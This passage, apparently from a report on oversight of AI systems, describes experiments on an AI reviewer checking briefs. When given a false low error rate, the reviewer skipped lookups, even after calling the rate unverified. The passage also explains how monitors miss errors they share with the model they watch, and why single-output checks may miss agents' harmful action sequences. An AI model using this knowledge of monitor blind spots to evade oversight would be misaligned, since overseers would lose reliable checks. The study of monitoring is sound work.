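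The instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes of work and an error that reached the client as 600 minutes. A full check counted as 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.5% (27/600). The reviewer checked every brief and let no wrong figure through when Lijo told it the true error rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

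The reviewer's calculation was right for the rate it received. Skipping the check loses an average of 18 minutes at a rate of 3%, which is less than 27, but 180 minutes at the true rate of 30%. Relying on the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors.

Lijo also told the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified, but this hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief, so its judgement was not the problem.

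In another part of the experiment, Lijo limited the number of lookups. The easiest errors to catch were figures from the wrong company, because the same number then appeared twice in the brief and the reviewer had a reason to be suspicious before looking anything up. Errors such as transposed digits or a figure from an earlier period left no such clue, and the reviewer caught them less often.

This was a small experiment on one reviewer, with planted errors. The smaller model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so a reviewer who expected few errors from it would normally have been right. That reviewer would be unprepared if the model suddenly became worse, for example after a faulty update. A company can guard against this by requiring some random lookups in every brief, whatever error rate it expects. With exactly three lookups, the reviewer in the experiment caught 48% of the planted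 errors.

### Errors that the monitor shares

Lijo's reviewer could consult the official statements, which the drafting model had not written. Many monitors can check outputs only against their own knowledge. If a monitor and the system it watches learned from the same text, they may have the same gaps and have learned the same false claims. The monitor will then rate those claims as plausible when the system repeats them.

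Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and 30 of them come from false beliefs that the monitor shares. The monitor catches none of those 30 and 80% of the other 70, for a total of 56. Adding a second copy of the monitor raises the total to 67 at best, if the two copies' remaining mistakes are independent, and no number of copies can raise it above 70. An equally good second monitor that shares none of these false beliefs would catch 80% of the 44 errors the first one missed, raising the total to 91.

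Both stages of the paper checker used GPT-5, so the second may have approved some of the first one's mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Their planted mistakes could not be used to measure it either, because people made them, and a monitor is less likely to share a human's deliberate mistake than one that a similar model made because of its training. Tests with planted mistakes may therefore overstate how well a monitor catches a similar system's own mistakes.

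### What the tests leave out for AI agents

None of these studies tested a monitor on deployed AI agents. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts, Bianchi and colleagues tested published papers, and Lijo tested one-page briefs. An agent may take thousands of steps and change files or send messages before anyone reads a flag. Its worst errors may also consist of actions that each look reasonable, so checks on single outputs could miss them.

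The hospital study by Farrell and colleagues suggests how a company could test a monitor on agents at work. Staff would investigate the most suspicious actions each week, using evidence that neither the agent nor the monitor produced. They would also need to investigate a random sample of the actions the monitor passed, which the hospital did not do. This sample has to be large to catch rare faults. If one in 1,000 passed actions is harmful, staff must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
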